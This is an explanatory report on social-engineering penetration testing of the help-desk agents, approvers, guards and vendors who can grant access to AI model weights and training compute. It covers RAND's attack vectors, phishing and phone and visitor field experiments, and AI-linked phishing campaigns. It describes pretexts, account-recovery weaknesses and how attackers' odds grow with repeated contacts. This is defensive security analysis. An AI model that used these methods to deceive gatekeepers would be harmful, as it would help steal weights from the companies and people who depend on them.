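# What penetration testing shows about the people who control access to AI model weights and compute

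## Who can grant access to model weights and compute, and how a pretext works

Penetration testing means attacking an organisation, with its permission, to find its weaknesses. Most testers look for flaws in software, but some also test the staff by phoning the help desk under a false name, sending employees deceptive emails, or arriving at the front desk with an invented reason for the visit. The results matter particularly to companies that build advanced AI, because much of their value is in a small set of files and computing accounts that ordinary employees and contractors can give an attacker access to. Almost none of the published tests took place at AI companies, however, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

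### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold nearly everything the model can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained that they attract thieves because running a finished model costs far less than developing one. Developers spend heavily on data, research and computation, and RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit, which the weights themselves may reveal) and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

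A developer cannot invalidate stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The thief can run the copy on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and can duplicate it or post it online. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document, provided that somebody is watching.

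Training infrastructure means the computing clusters, accounts and software that a company uses to train and run its models. "Compute" is the processing power they supply. An intruder may want access to the infrastructure because the weights pass through it, or may want the compute itself. RAND mentions that attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a program that many AI companies use to spread work across machines, to steal computing time and mine cryptocurrency. The owner can end that kind of theft by shutting the intruder out, but an intruder who has copied the weights still has them.

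### The gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is anyone whose decision or action can grant access to weights or training infrastructure. This includes people who don't have permission to use the weights themselves. For example, a help-desk agent may be unable to open the weight files but able to reset the login of an engineer who can.

| Gatekeeper | What this person can grant |
|---|---|
| Help-desk agent | Account recovery: a new password or login device for someone who reports losing the old one, and with it all of that employee's access |
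| Access approver, often a manager or the owner of a system | Permission for an account to read weights or use a cluster |
| Cluster administrator | New accounts, keys and changed settings, sometimes including emergency access that skips the usual approval |
| Recruiter or hiring manager | A job, which brings a company account, a laptop and a place among colleagues |
| Receptionist or guard | Entry to the building |
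| Data-centre technician | Physical contact with the machines and their storage |
| Support staff at a cloud provider or vendor | Recovery of the company's accounts with that supplier, or use of the supplier's own access to company systems |

Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of protection often leave certain staff with "break glass" access, an emergency override that can include every relevant encryption key. These staff may work in technical operations or in the legal department, which needs the access for compliance. RAND was especially worried about this access because it bypasses most other defences and some of the departments that have it know little about technology. It had similar concerns about the procedures for a forgotten password or lost security key, which companies tend to neglect while focusing on the main login.

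Some gatekeepers work for other companies. Attackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The hacking group Lapsus$ reached Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through a vendor with access to Okta's systems. An AI company that rents computers from a cloud provider likewise depends on that provider's support desk to keep attackers out.

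RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable. Reducing the number of authorised users does not by itself reduce the number of people who can grant access. If thirty engineers can read the weights and two hundred support agents can restore a lost login, an attacker can try to deceive any of the two hundred agents, unless the company excludes the engineers' accounts from the ordinary recovery process.

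### What makes something a pretext

A pretext is a false identity or story that someone uses to get access or information from a person. The attacker works out who has the authority to grant something and who could plausibly ask for it, then poses as the second person and makes a request that would be routine if the story were true. For example, a help desk restores access for employees who have lost it, so an attacker who passes for such an employee is asking the agent to do their job. The gatekeeper usually applies the normal rules to a false fact, so even a conscientious one can follow the procedure exactly and still admit the wrong person if no step checks that fact.

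A pretext deceives a gatekeeper who would refuse if they knew the truth. A bribed gatekeeper knows enough to refuse but helps anyway, so better identity checks do little against bribery. Exploiting a software flaw does not depend on a gatekeeper's decision.

Mass phishing is harder to distinguish from a pretext aimed at a gatekeeper, because it also depends on a false identity. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate the branding of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude. The sender of a bulk message needs a few recipients to respond and hardly cares which ones, while someone using a pretext against a gatekeeper chooses one person for what that person can grant. This is a difference of degree, and it is shrinking. RAND observed in 2024 that a tailored message already took little effort per target and that language models were automating the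 work.

A real contractor who exaggerates her authority is a harder case. Suppose a technician from a cooling firm has a genuine badge and a genuine work order for the plant room. She falsely tells a guard that the head of operations has also cleared her for the room that holds the weight servers, and the guard lets her in. This is a pretext even though she is who she says she is, because the guard acted on a false story. Checking her badge would not have exposed the lie. The guard needed to confirm her authority with someone else.

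Whether the case involves a pretext depends on its details. If she believed she had clearance, the guard made the same mistake but nobody deceived him. If she did have clearance and only inflated her job title, the lie gained her nothing. In the original version, she is also an insider, a person who misuses legitimate access, but her deception of the guard is still a pretext. Because the categories overlap, a company that assigns insiders and pretexts to separate teams may find that neither team has planned for her.

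### Deception among RAND's attack vectors

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might steal weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

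Social engineering, the security trade's term for manipulating people into helping an attack, is formally one of the 38. It sits among the ways to compromise existing credentials, and RAND calls it relatively cheap and low in risk for the attacker. The single entry understates the role of deception, which turns up under several other headings:

- Account recovery and urgent-access procedures belong to the category of bypassing the main security system.
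- False stories at the door belong to physical access. RAND's example is a group that posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices to record keystrokes.
- Vendors with access to a company's information come under supply-chain attacks.
- "Candidate placement", in which an adversary gets its own person hired, comes under human intelligence, together with bribery and extortion.

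The experts also scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protections, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even as one step of many. Their opinions varied little on stolen credentials but a great deal on human intelligence. The scores are informed judgements about what attackers can do and don't measure how often real staff give in to these attacks.

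RAND used these judgements to build five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, and level 5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was out of reach. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark list of measures, including some for personnel. RAND offers the lists as calibration for security teams, not as a formal compliance standard.

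RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with encrypted weights but help desk staff who are easily deceived has not reached the level its encryption might suggest. Level 3 is the first designed for an attacker who already has an insider's access. Its measures against such an attacker also limit an outsider who has gained access to an employee's account by deception, because they restrict what the account can do.

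In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, advances of this kind halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The report identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels", which supplement the original levels (now called "weight security levels"). A company may aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

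Participants in that study rated human-intelligence threats, and other risks from weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability, including amateurs. That finding concerns insights and applies only partly to weights. An insight may be short enough to convey in a brief conversation or, in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example, a glimpse of a screen, so a researcher who believes a false story can reveal it immediately. Weights are terabytes of numbers, too much to convey that way. To get them by deception, an attacker must persuade someone to grant access to a system and then move the files out, and each step gives the company another chance to notice.

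### Two attempts from the AI field

The security company Proofpoint documented a recent series of pretexts in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October. It attributes them to a group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In February, the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From 8 July, the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

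Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, reports that the opening message in the July approach invited the expert to join a nonexistent AI advisory committee or to help with a Senate report on export controls. It asked for nothing sensitive. Only experts who replied received a link, which led to a fake login page that could capture both a password and a one-time code. By then the target had accepted the sender as a colleague. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) had warned in December 2025 that impostors had used the same tactic since at least 2023, posing as White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress.

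One target, Alex Engler, is a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He asked others in the field and found that he was dealing with an impostor. This was an informal version of out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a channel the requester did not supply. Proofpoint similarly advised treating unexpected approaches from supposed experts as a possible pretext and checking them through "another independent medium".

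The group targeted fewer than ten people, and Engler's account of seeing through the story is not enough to estimate how often such approaches fail. The targets did not control access to model weights. Proofpoint inferred from their work on regulation and export controls that the group wanted intelligence on US policymaking, not just technology. It linked the group to China based on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets; Beijing has long denied conducting cyberespionage. The February email is more relevant to an AI company, because the sender used an employee's name to try to deceive people outside the firm.

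An earlier attempt targeted an AI company's own staff. In May 2024, Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported Proofpoint's finding that fewer than ten people tied to one leading US AI organisation had received emails meant to install malware. That October, OpenAI described such a campaign against its employees in *SweetSpecter* (2024) and named a suspected China-based group as the sender. The group posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file that supposedly showed the errors. The pretext suited its targets because employees of a software company expect complaints from users. Opening the file would have given the group control of the employee's computer. OpenAI also found related ChatGPT accounts whose users had asked for variations on a job-recruitment message, which suggests that the group was preparing other pretexts.

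*OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported that the attack failed. OpenAI's security team contacted the people it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The episode is therefore evidence about OpenAI's filters and does not show how its staff would have responded to the pretext. The group also emailed some employees' personal accounts, which a company's mail filters do not cover.

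## What a test of staff measures

Testers try a pretext on staff and record the failure rate, which is the share of people contacted who did what the tester wanted. Many also record the reporting rate, the share who alerted the organisation. Both rates depend heavily on the tester's choices as well as on the staff.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How it arises | What it can show | What it leaves open |
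|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing simulation | An organisation sends its own staff a harmless deceptive message | Failure and reporting rates across thousands of people | Whether a click would have led to a break-in, and how the same people would handle a phone call or a visitor |
| Field experiment | Researchers repeat one kind of approach under fixed rules | Which step of a procedure gives way, and how often | How a freer or better-informed attacker would fare |
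| Red-team exercise | Authorised testers imitate a real attacker with a goal, against a whole organisation | Whether a route to the goal exists and whether the defenders notice | How often that route would work, since one team usually tries it once |
| Real incident | A real attacker tries to get in | What attackers do when no rules bind them | The failure rate, since nobody counts the attempts that went unnoticed |

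Intruders posing as janitors got into Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, so the pretext can work, but nobody knows how many similar groups guards have turned away.

Phishing simulations, by contrast, give precise counts, but what they count may not matter much. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns that a large research university ran on 19,341 of its staff. The staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but in the campaigns where the platform could record it, only 2.99% went on to submit login details. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, point out that the click counts can be wrong too, because security software sometimes opens links automatically. The logs also omit employees who phone the help desk instead of pressing the report button.

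### How hard the lure was

The content of a lure, the deceptive message in a phishing simulation, can change the result more than anything about the staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has reported click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% across different exercises. In a trial at UC San Diego, click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the lure, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Dameff and Mirian (2025), two researchers from that trial, conclude in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

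NIST developed its Phish Scale so that organisations could account for how hard a phishing email is to detect. A rater first counts the cues that might give the email away, since fewer cues make it harder to detect (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023, *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*). The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling errors, disguised links and generic greetings. Up to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

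The rater then judges how well the story fits the people who will receive it, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get an even score from 0 to 8:

1. The email imitates a real workplace process.
2. It is relevant to the recipient's job.
3. It fits current events inside or outside the workplace.
4. It makes the recipient worry about the consequences of not clicking.
5. The recipient has had training or warnings about this kind of message.

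The alignment rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, and ranges from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below means weak alignment, 11 to 17 means medium, and 18 or above means strong. An email with few cues and medium or strong alignment is "very difficult" to detect, while one with many cues and weak alignment is "least difficult".

Suppose a false notice of a late payment contains five cues. For the finance department, a rater might give it 6, 8, 2 and 6, then subtract 4 for training. The total of 18 makes the email very difficult. For a team of AI researchers, the scores might be 2, 0, 2 and 4, minus the same 4, and the total of 4 makes the same email only moderately difficult. A company-wide average from generic emails is therefore weak evidence about the company's gatekeepers. Help-desk agents handle account recovery requests all day, so a pretext built on one would fit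 their work far better than most simulated emails do.

Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, each of whom received one of 19 emails. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, so the scale helps predict a group's click rate but not which individuals will click. Rozema and Davis note that a company with a target such as a 2% click rate may be able to meet it by sending easy emails.

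The scale may also become less useful over time, because AI can write phishing emails without the errors that raters count. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later NIST study with Walmart, tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Its preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking.

### Missing control groups

If the failure rate falls from 15% to 7% after a company trains its staff, the training may have worked, or the second email may have been easier to recognize as a test. A control group that receives the same emails without the training would settle the question, but ordinary company logs seldom include one.

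Many simulation platforms show a training page only to people who click, so the trained group consists of people who have already failed. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, so the gap alone doesn't show that the training page backfired. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues attributed between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points to the earlier click and the page that followed it. The estimates vary this much with the statistical method because the training was not assigned at random.

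### What testers may not do

Real attackers have more time than testers and fewer ethical limits. In tests under TIBER, a European framework for testing financial institutions, a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario, while an advanced attacker may spend six months to two years, according to *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, an article by the security firm mnemonic. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* guidance (2025) requires a red team to list in advance the techniques it may and may not use, including its ethical limits on deceiving people. Contracts for these tests normally rule out threats, blackmail and bribes, so the tests cannot measure how many gatekeepers would take a bribe. Phishing simulations can also leave out methods that a criminal could use. Rozema and Davis, for example, excluded distressing lures such as a family emergency.

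A responsible company would accept such limits, even though they make a test less realistic, because deception can harm staff. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that deceiving employees in person can upset them, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. A practitioner's 2017 post, *Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests*, is anecdotal, but it describes testers who threatened support staff and one who repeatedly followed an employee home until she called the police. She believed that she had a stalker, and she later quit her job.

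The restrictions make staff look more resistant than they would be against a real attacker. Another common practice, giving the red team a "leg-up" (information or access that it did not win for itself), can make them look less resistant. The *TIBER-NO Leg-up Guidance* from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, justifies this as compensation for testers' limited time and resources and the ethical limits they work under. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) notes that some exercises start with the red team already inside. A team that reaches the model weights from an account the company gave it has tested the internal defences, but not the help desk. To learn about gatekeepers from a red-team report, a reader has to check which steps the team completed by deceiving someone.

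### Who publishes the figures

Much of the public data comes from companies that sell simulations or training, and alarming results help their sales. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a click rate of 5.42% and a reporting rate of 10.5%, and treats the reporting rate alone as proof that "more education is required". A low reporting rate may be a problem, but it does not show that education would help.

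Reporting a relative difference can also make a result seem larger. Keepnet, which sells simulated phone and text attacks, publicised Verizon's finding that the median click rate was 40% higher in phone-based simulations than in email ones. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) also gives the medians, which were 2% for phone-based simulations and 1.4% for email. Verizon "struggled to find companies" that simulate voice and text attacks at all, so data are scarcest for the kind of attack a help desk is likely to face.

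Vendors choose which results to release, and a company that does badly in a private test has little reason to publish. Outsiders cannot tell how much this selection changes the averages. But a commercial interest does not make a result wrong. Rozema and Davis worked with a training vendor and still reported in their paper's title that the training does not work. Dameff and Mirian ask whether vendors should be the ones to collect, release and analyse the data.

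### Careless staff or a weak procedure

When a deception succeeds, a report usually records that an employee failed. This can mean that the employee broke a sound procedure, for example by resetting a password without the required check. It can also mean that the employee followed the procedure, but the procedure accepts something an impostor can supply.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, by Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which the two can be counted separately. In 2019, research assistants made 50 calls to the support lines of five US phone companies, each time asking to move a customer's number to a new SIM card. An attacker who succeeds in this receives the victim's calls and login codes. The researchers controlled all the accounts, and the callers pretended to know only the customer's name and number. They followed a fixed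 script and used no further persuasion.

Thirty-nine of the 50 calls succeeded. In 30 of them, the agent asked for proof of identity and accepted an answer that an impostor could obtain or arrange. In the other nine, the agent made the change without any successful check, and the company's software allowed it.

All 30 calls to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded because the verification questions were weak, so stricter obedience to the rules would have changed little. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers could not answer any of the questions and got through only when an agent skipped the check, which happened in nine of 20 calls. Software that blocked unverified changes would have stopped all nine. But the questions at those two companies were also weak. Most relied on public records that the callers had agreed not to use, so a better-prepared attacker might still have got through.

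The experiment covered prepaid accounts, and T-Mobile later dropped one of the weak checks. An AI company's help desk does similar work when it restores a lost login, but it has an advantage over a phone company because its callers are colleagues whom someone else there knows.

Suppose an impostor calls that help desk, having found the answers to its required questions elsewhere. The agent asks every question, hears the right answers and resets a cluster administrator's login. The agent followed the procedure, and a more careful agent would have done the same, so retraining would not fix the weakness.

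It is harder to say whether the agent or the procedure failed if the agent noticed something odd, such as a long pause before an easy answer, but went ahead because the answers were correct. If the rules say to stop and escalate any doubt, the agent broke them. But almost every successful deception looks suspicious afterwards, so a company that tells its staff to be vigilant can blame them when its questions were too weak. A fairer test is whether an agent who completed every specific, checkable step would still have let the caller in. If so, the procedure failed, whatever else the agent might have noticed.

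People sometimes break a rule because it is impractical. If an agent must phone the employee's manager at night, when managers never answer, the agent will sooner or later skip the call. The agent will look careless in the record, but the company needs a check that works at night.

A test can separate these faults only if the tester knows the rules and records which steps the employee took. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment*, a guide for testers, recommends tying each test to a control the organisation has already defined. Phishing simulations are often not tied to one. Opening emails and following links is part of most office jobs, so a person who clicks may have broken no specific rule.

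### The case against relying on judgement

Even where the procedure is sound, a company probably should not make its employees' judgement the main control if each contact has some chance *p* of success, the attacker can keep trying, and earlier failures do not warn the defender.

If the contacts are independent, each person refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* people refuse with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

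1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 10% and 20 independent contacts, the chance that at least one contact succeeds is 88%. With a failure rate of 2% and 100 contacts, it is 87%. A company that cut its failure rate from 10% to 2% would force an attacker to make about five times as many contacts, but would be hardly any safer from an attacker willing to make them.

People do not all have the same *p*, as the university's repeat clickers suggest. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that 32.1% of 14,733 employees clicked on at least one simulated email over 15 months, so about two-thirds never did. The average rate gives the right answer if the attacker contacts a different, randomly chosen person each time, but it overstates the chance of success if the attacker keeps contacting one person. Suppose half the staff give way 20% of the time and the other half never do, so the average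 is 10%. Contacting 20 different people succeeds about 88% of the time, but contacting one randomly chosen person 20 times succeeds only 49% of the time, because that person may never give way.

An attacker may also contact only a few people. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in each of the two campaigns against people in the AI field described earlier. An attacker who contacts nine people would succeed with at least one of them 61% of the time at a failure rate of 10%, but only 17% of the time at 2%. Lowering the failure rate therefore helps much more against an attacker who has few suitable targets or wants to stay unnoticed.

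### What a warning changes

Employees do report suspicious messages, so the premise that failed attempts give no warning is the easiest to challenge. Some tests deliberately limit the spread of such warnings. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long simulation that divided staff into 30 groups, partly to make them less likely to alert one another. This helps to measure each person's own judgement, but it weakens a defence that a real organisation would have.

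Suppose instead that the attacker contacts people in turn and that the first report ends the campaign. Each person gives way with probability *p*, reports with probability *r*, or does neither, in which case the attacker moves on. The people who do neither only prolong the contest, so the attacker wins with probability

*p* / (*p* + *r*).

The result depends only on the ratio of reports to failures. Some practitioners already track a similar ratio, which *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) calls the resilience rate.

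| Study | Clicked (*p*) | Reported (*r*) | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, Walmart | 7.22% | 16.81% | 30% |
| Rozema and Davis, financial technology firm | 10.4% | 9.6% | 52% |
| Hydari and colleagues, university | 12.47% | 5.62% | 69% |

At Walmart's rates, an attacker whom nobody reported would have a more than 50% chance of success after ten contacts, and the chance would approach 100% with more contacts. If the first report ends the campaign, the chance stays at about 30% no matter how many people are left to contact. The 30% estimate relies on three assumptions.

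The formula assumes that nobody both clicks and reports, but at the university some people could click first and report later, when the damage might already have happened. The published summary of the Walmart study does not give the number of people who did both. If everyone who clicked also reported afterwards, only 9.59% would have reported without clicking, and the attacker's chance would rise to 43%.

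Many attackers email everyone at once, so the outcome depends on whether someone reports the email before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis found that the report came first for nine of the 17 emails that drew both, or 53%, close to the 48% that the formula predicts. Seventeen emails are too few to confirm the formula, and the share varied between groups from 29% to 75%.

The response to a report can't be instant, because someone must read the report, recognise the attack and block it. In the same study, half the reports took longer than 21 minutes. If the attacker could reach ten more people after the first report, the chance of success at Walmart's rates would rise from 30% to 67%.

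The formula also assumes that the first report stops the attacker permanently, but it may end only one campaign. An attacker who ran three campaigns, each with a new pretext and the same 30% chance of success, would succeed at least once in about 66% of cases. Warnings therefore weaken the argument but do not overturn it, unless the organisation learns enough from each failed campaign to make the next one harder.

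All these calculations also assume that somebody can notice the deception. When an impostor's answers satisfy a weak procedure, the call looks normal to the agent, who has nothing to report. The failure rate is then close to 100% and the reporting rate close to zero, so the attacker needs only one call.

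## How often staff give way to emails, phone calls and visitors

Most figures on how often employees are deceived cover email, but an attacker who wants one particular person's help may phone or visit instead. Researchers have tested all three in field experiments, mainly at universities. Unless noted otherwise, the failure rates here are for people who had no special preparation.

### Emails

At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues tested an email, a phone call and a visit. Bullée's doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering* (2017), describes a deceptive email that asked 593 people for personal information. Of those who received a generic version, 19.3% gave it, compared with 28.9% of those whose email opened with a personalised sentence. Because these people gave away information, the rates are more serious than click rates of the same size.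 In a later summary published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée added that young employees with only a few years of service were the most vulnerable to the email, which matters for fast-growing companies because they have many such employees.

In a 2009 experiment, *Social engineering assessing vulnerabilities in practice*, researchers sent emails about a false software update to 152 staff of one organisation. This deceived 23% of them in about three and a half hours, before the IT department asked the researchers to stop. The emails had gone out near the end of the working day, so more people would probably have given way if the experiment had continued. But a real attacker would also have had less time once the IT department noticed.

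Researchers disagree about which kind of appeal works best. Hydari and colleagues review one experiment in which an appeal to authority was effective with about 62,000 employees of a British public body. In another they review, with 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest, authority made people less likely to comply. Bullée found that authority had no effect.

How well an email's story fits the recipient, which NIST's Phish Scale rates, affects click rates more consistently. In a third experiment from the same review, 7,225 undergraduates each received one of eight emails. The average click rate was 13.3%, but it was 37.3% for an email that threatened their course registration, which matters to almost any student.

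### Phone calls

In the phone experiment, reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students in their early twenties called 48 researchers who worked in one building at Twente. The callers claimed that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and offered to help, then asked the researcher to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. A real attacker could have taken over the computer this way. In the control group, 12 of 26 people (46%) ran the program.

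That baseline is rough, because with only 26 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 65%. Some of the 26 may also have received a warning and forgotten it. Bullée and colleagues had arranged for about two-thirds of the potential participants to receive a leaflet about phone scams, and they counted anyone who could not remember it as a control. The leaflet lowered the failure rate only briefly. Including people who forgot it may have raised the control group's rate, since forgetful people may be easier to deceive than the average employee. Bullée's thesis, which draws on a larger sample of 92 people, gives a rate of 40% for those without a warning.

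Calls in a much larger American experiment succeeded far less often. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues used an automated system to call 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University during one week in March 2017. A recorded message gave people a false reason for the call and asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which a criminal could use for identity fraud. For ethical reasons, the system recorded only whether people pressed any digits. Tu and colleagues counted 111 people, or 3.7%, as "possibly tricked" because they entered something and did not say afterwards that they had seen through the call.

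The team tried ten versions of the call on 300 phones each. Five of them bear on whether the displayed number or name makes a difference:

| Claimed caller and story | Area code displayed | Name displayed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Washington, DC | None | 0.7% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Toll-free | None | 4.0% |
| Tax authority, lawsuit | Local | None | 2.0% |
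| Employer, withheld pay | Local | None | 7.0% |
| Employer, withheld pay | Local | Payroll office | 10.3% |

In their abstract, Tu and colleagues highlight spoofed caller ID, meaning a false number or name on the phone's screen, as having a significant effect, but their results only partly support this. For legal and ethical reasons, they had the university's phone service list the calling number in its directory under a name that sounded like a payroll office, rather than spoof a real contact. The rate was 10.3% with the name and 7.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.147). Using a toll-free number instead of a Washington one had a small but statistically significant effect.

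The story had the clearest effect. Calls supposedly from the employer deceived 39 of 600 people, while calls supposedly from the tax authority deceived three of 600. In that comparison, the employer calls displayed a local number and the tax calls a Washington one, so the number may explain part of the gap. But among calls that displayed local numbers, the employer story still deceived 7.0% of people and the tax story 2.0%. Several people who saw through the tax calls said they already knew that the authority does not phone people in this way. Staff have no such general knowledge about calls from their own payroll office or from a colleague who has lost a login device.

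The Arizona rates are not comparable with the 46% at Twente. Bullée and colleagues counted only people who answered and spoke to a live caller, whereas Tu and colleagues counted every number they dialled, and most of their calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who heard the message and pressed a key to continue, 148 (58%) entered digits. That figure overestimates how many would give way, because the most suspicious people had probably hung up by then. The 2% median that Verizon reported for phone-based simulations may also be low if the vendors counted unanswered calls, as Tu and colleagues did.

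Staff at the Arizona journalism school recognised the calls as a scam within three hours. Tu and colleagues had briefed the university's help desk to take such reports, but the school emailed a warning to its own staff instead. The school had less than 2% of the phones in the experiment, and the warning did not noticeably change how many people responded. A report can protect a whole organisation only if it reaches someone who can warn everyone or block the calls.

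### Visitors

The highest compliance rate at Twente came from a visit. For *Physical location of smart key activators* (2018), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 27 students to the offices of 116 researchers. The students claimed to work for the university's facilities department, said there was a problem with the locks, and asked to take away each researcher's electronic office key. Sixty-eight researchers (58.6%) handed over their key. None of the 116 reported earlier training on this kind of deception.

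The visitors said that the key had stopped working and needed reactivating at a machine elsewhere in the building. Nobody tried the key in the door or went along to the machine. Bullée and colleagues had expected people with a longer walk to be more willing to hand over the key. Distance made no difference, so saving effort does not seem to explain why so many agreed. Those who agreed said the story seemed legitimate, they wanted to help, or they already knew of trouble with the locks. Those who refused said they did not know the visitor, they could reactivate the key themselves, or the key opened several doors.

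The students' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and those who made more visits tended to have higher rates. Bullée and colleagues suggest that practice made the students more effective, but it may be that the more persuasive students made more visits. Either way, an average across 27 students, most with little or no experience, probably understates what a practised attacker could do.

The visitors did not have to get past a guard or a reception desk, and the people they deceived were academics in an open university building. Published failure rates for guards and receptionists are much harder to find than rates for email. The harm to staff that Dimkov and colleagues warned about gives organisations a reason to run fewer such tests. A company that has never tested its front desk has little published evidence to rely on instead.

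### What people expect of themselves

Hardly anyone expects to be deceived in these ways. CREST's summary includes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, in which none thought they would install the software after the call and 3% thought they would hand over their key to the visitor. In the experiments, 40% of unwarned people installed the software and 59% handed over their key.

An AI company therefore cannot learn how its gatekeepers would behave by asking them. Managers are likely to misjudge their staff in the same way, and a manager who believes nobody would fall for such a call has little reason to pay for a better procedure.

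The survey also casts doubt on studies that measure what people say they would do. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), participants responded to examples of deceptive messages and calls. Ordinary phishing emails succeeded 48.3% of the time, text messages 13.3% and phone calls 6.6%. Distrust was the most common reason people gave for rejecting the calls. At Twente, where people did not know that they were in an experiment, the phone call worked more often than the email. The stories and participants differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the 6.6% is weak evidence that staff resist phone calls, because it is easy to be distrustful when looking at an example of a scam.

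### AI voices on the phone

AI can now supply the voice for a deceptive call, and some systems can carry on the whole conversation. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people respond to such calls. Each of the 4,100 US adults in the study received a recording or transcript of a call and was asked how they would respond. The AI voices came from Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs, and recordings of human callers served as the control. The scams involved a payment card, an email account, a charitable donation, a grandparent and the police, and a sister in distress.

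Overall, 16.5% of participants said that they would or might comply. The rate reached 36% for the sister's plea, which used a cloned voice (an AI imitation of a particular person's speech), and was much lower for calls about a payment card or email account. The rate was also high when a human caller asked for a donation, with about a third of the people who heard the request saying that they would or might give.

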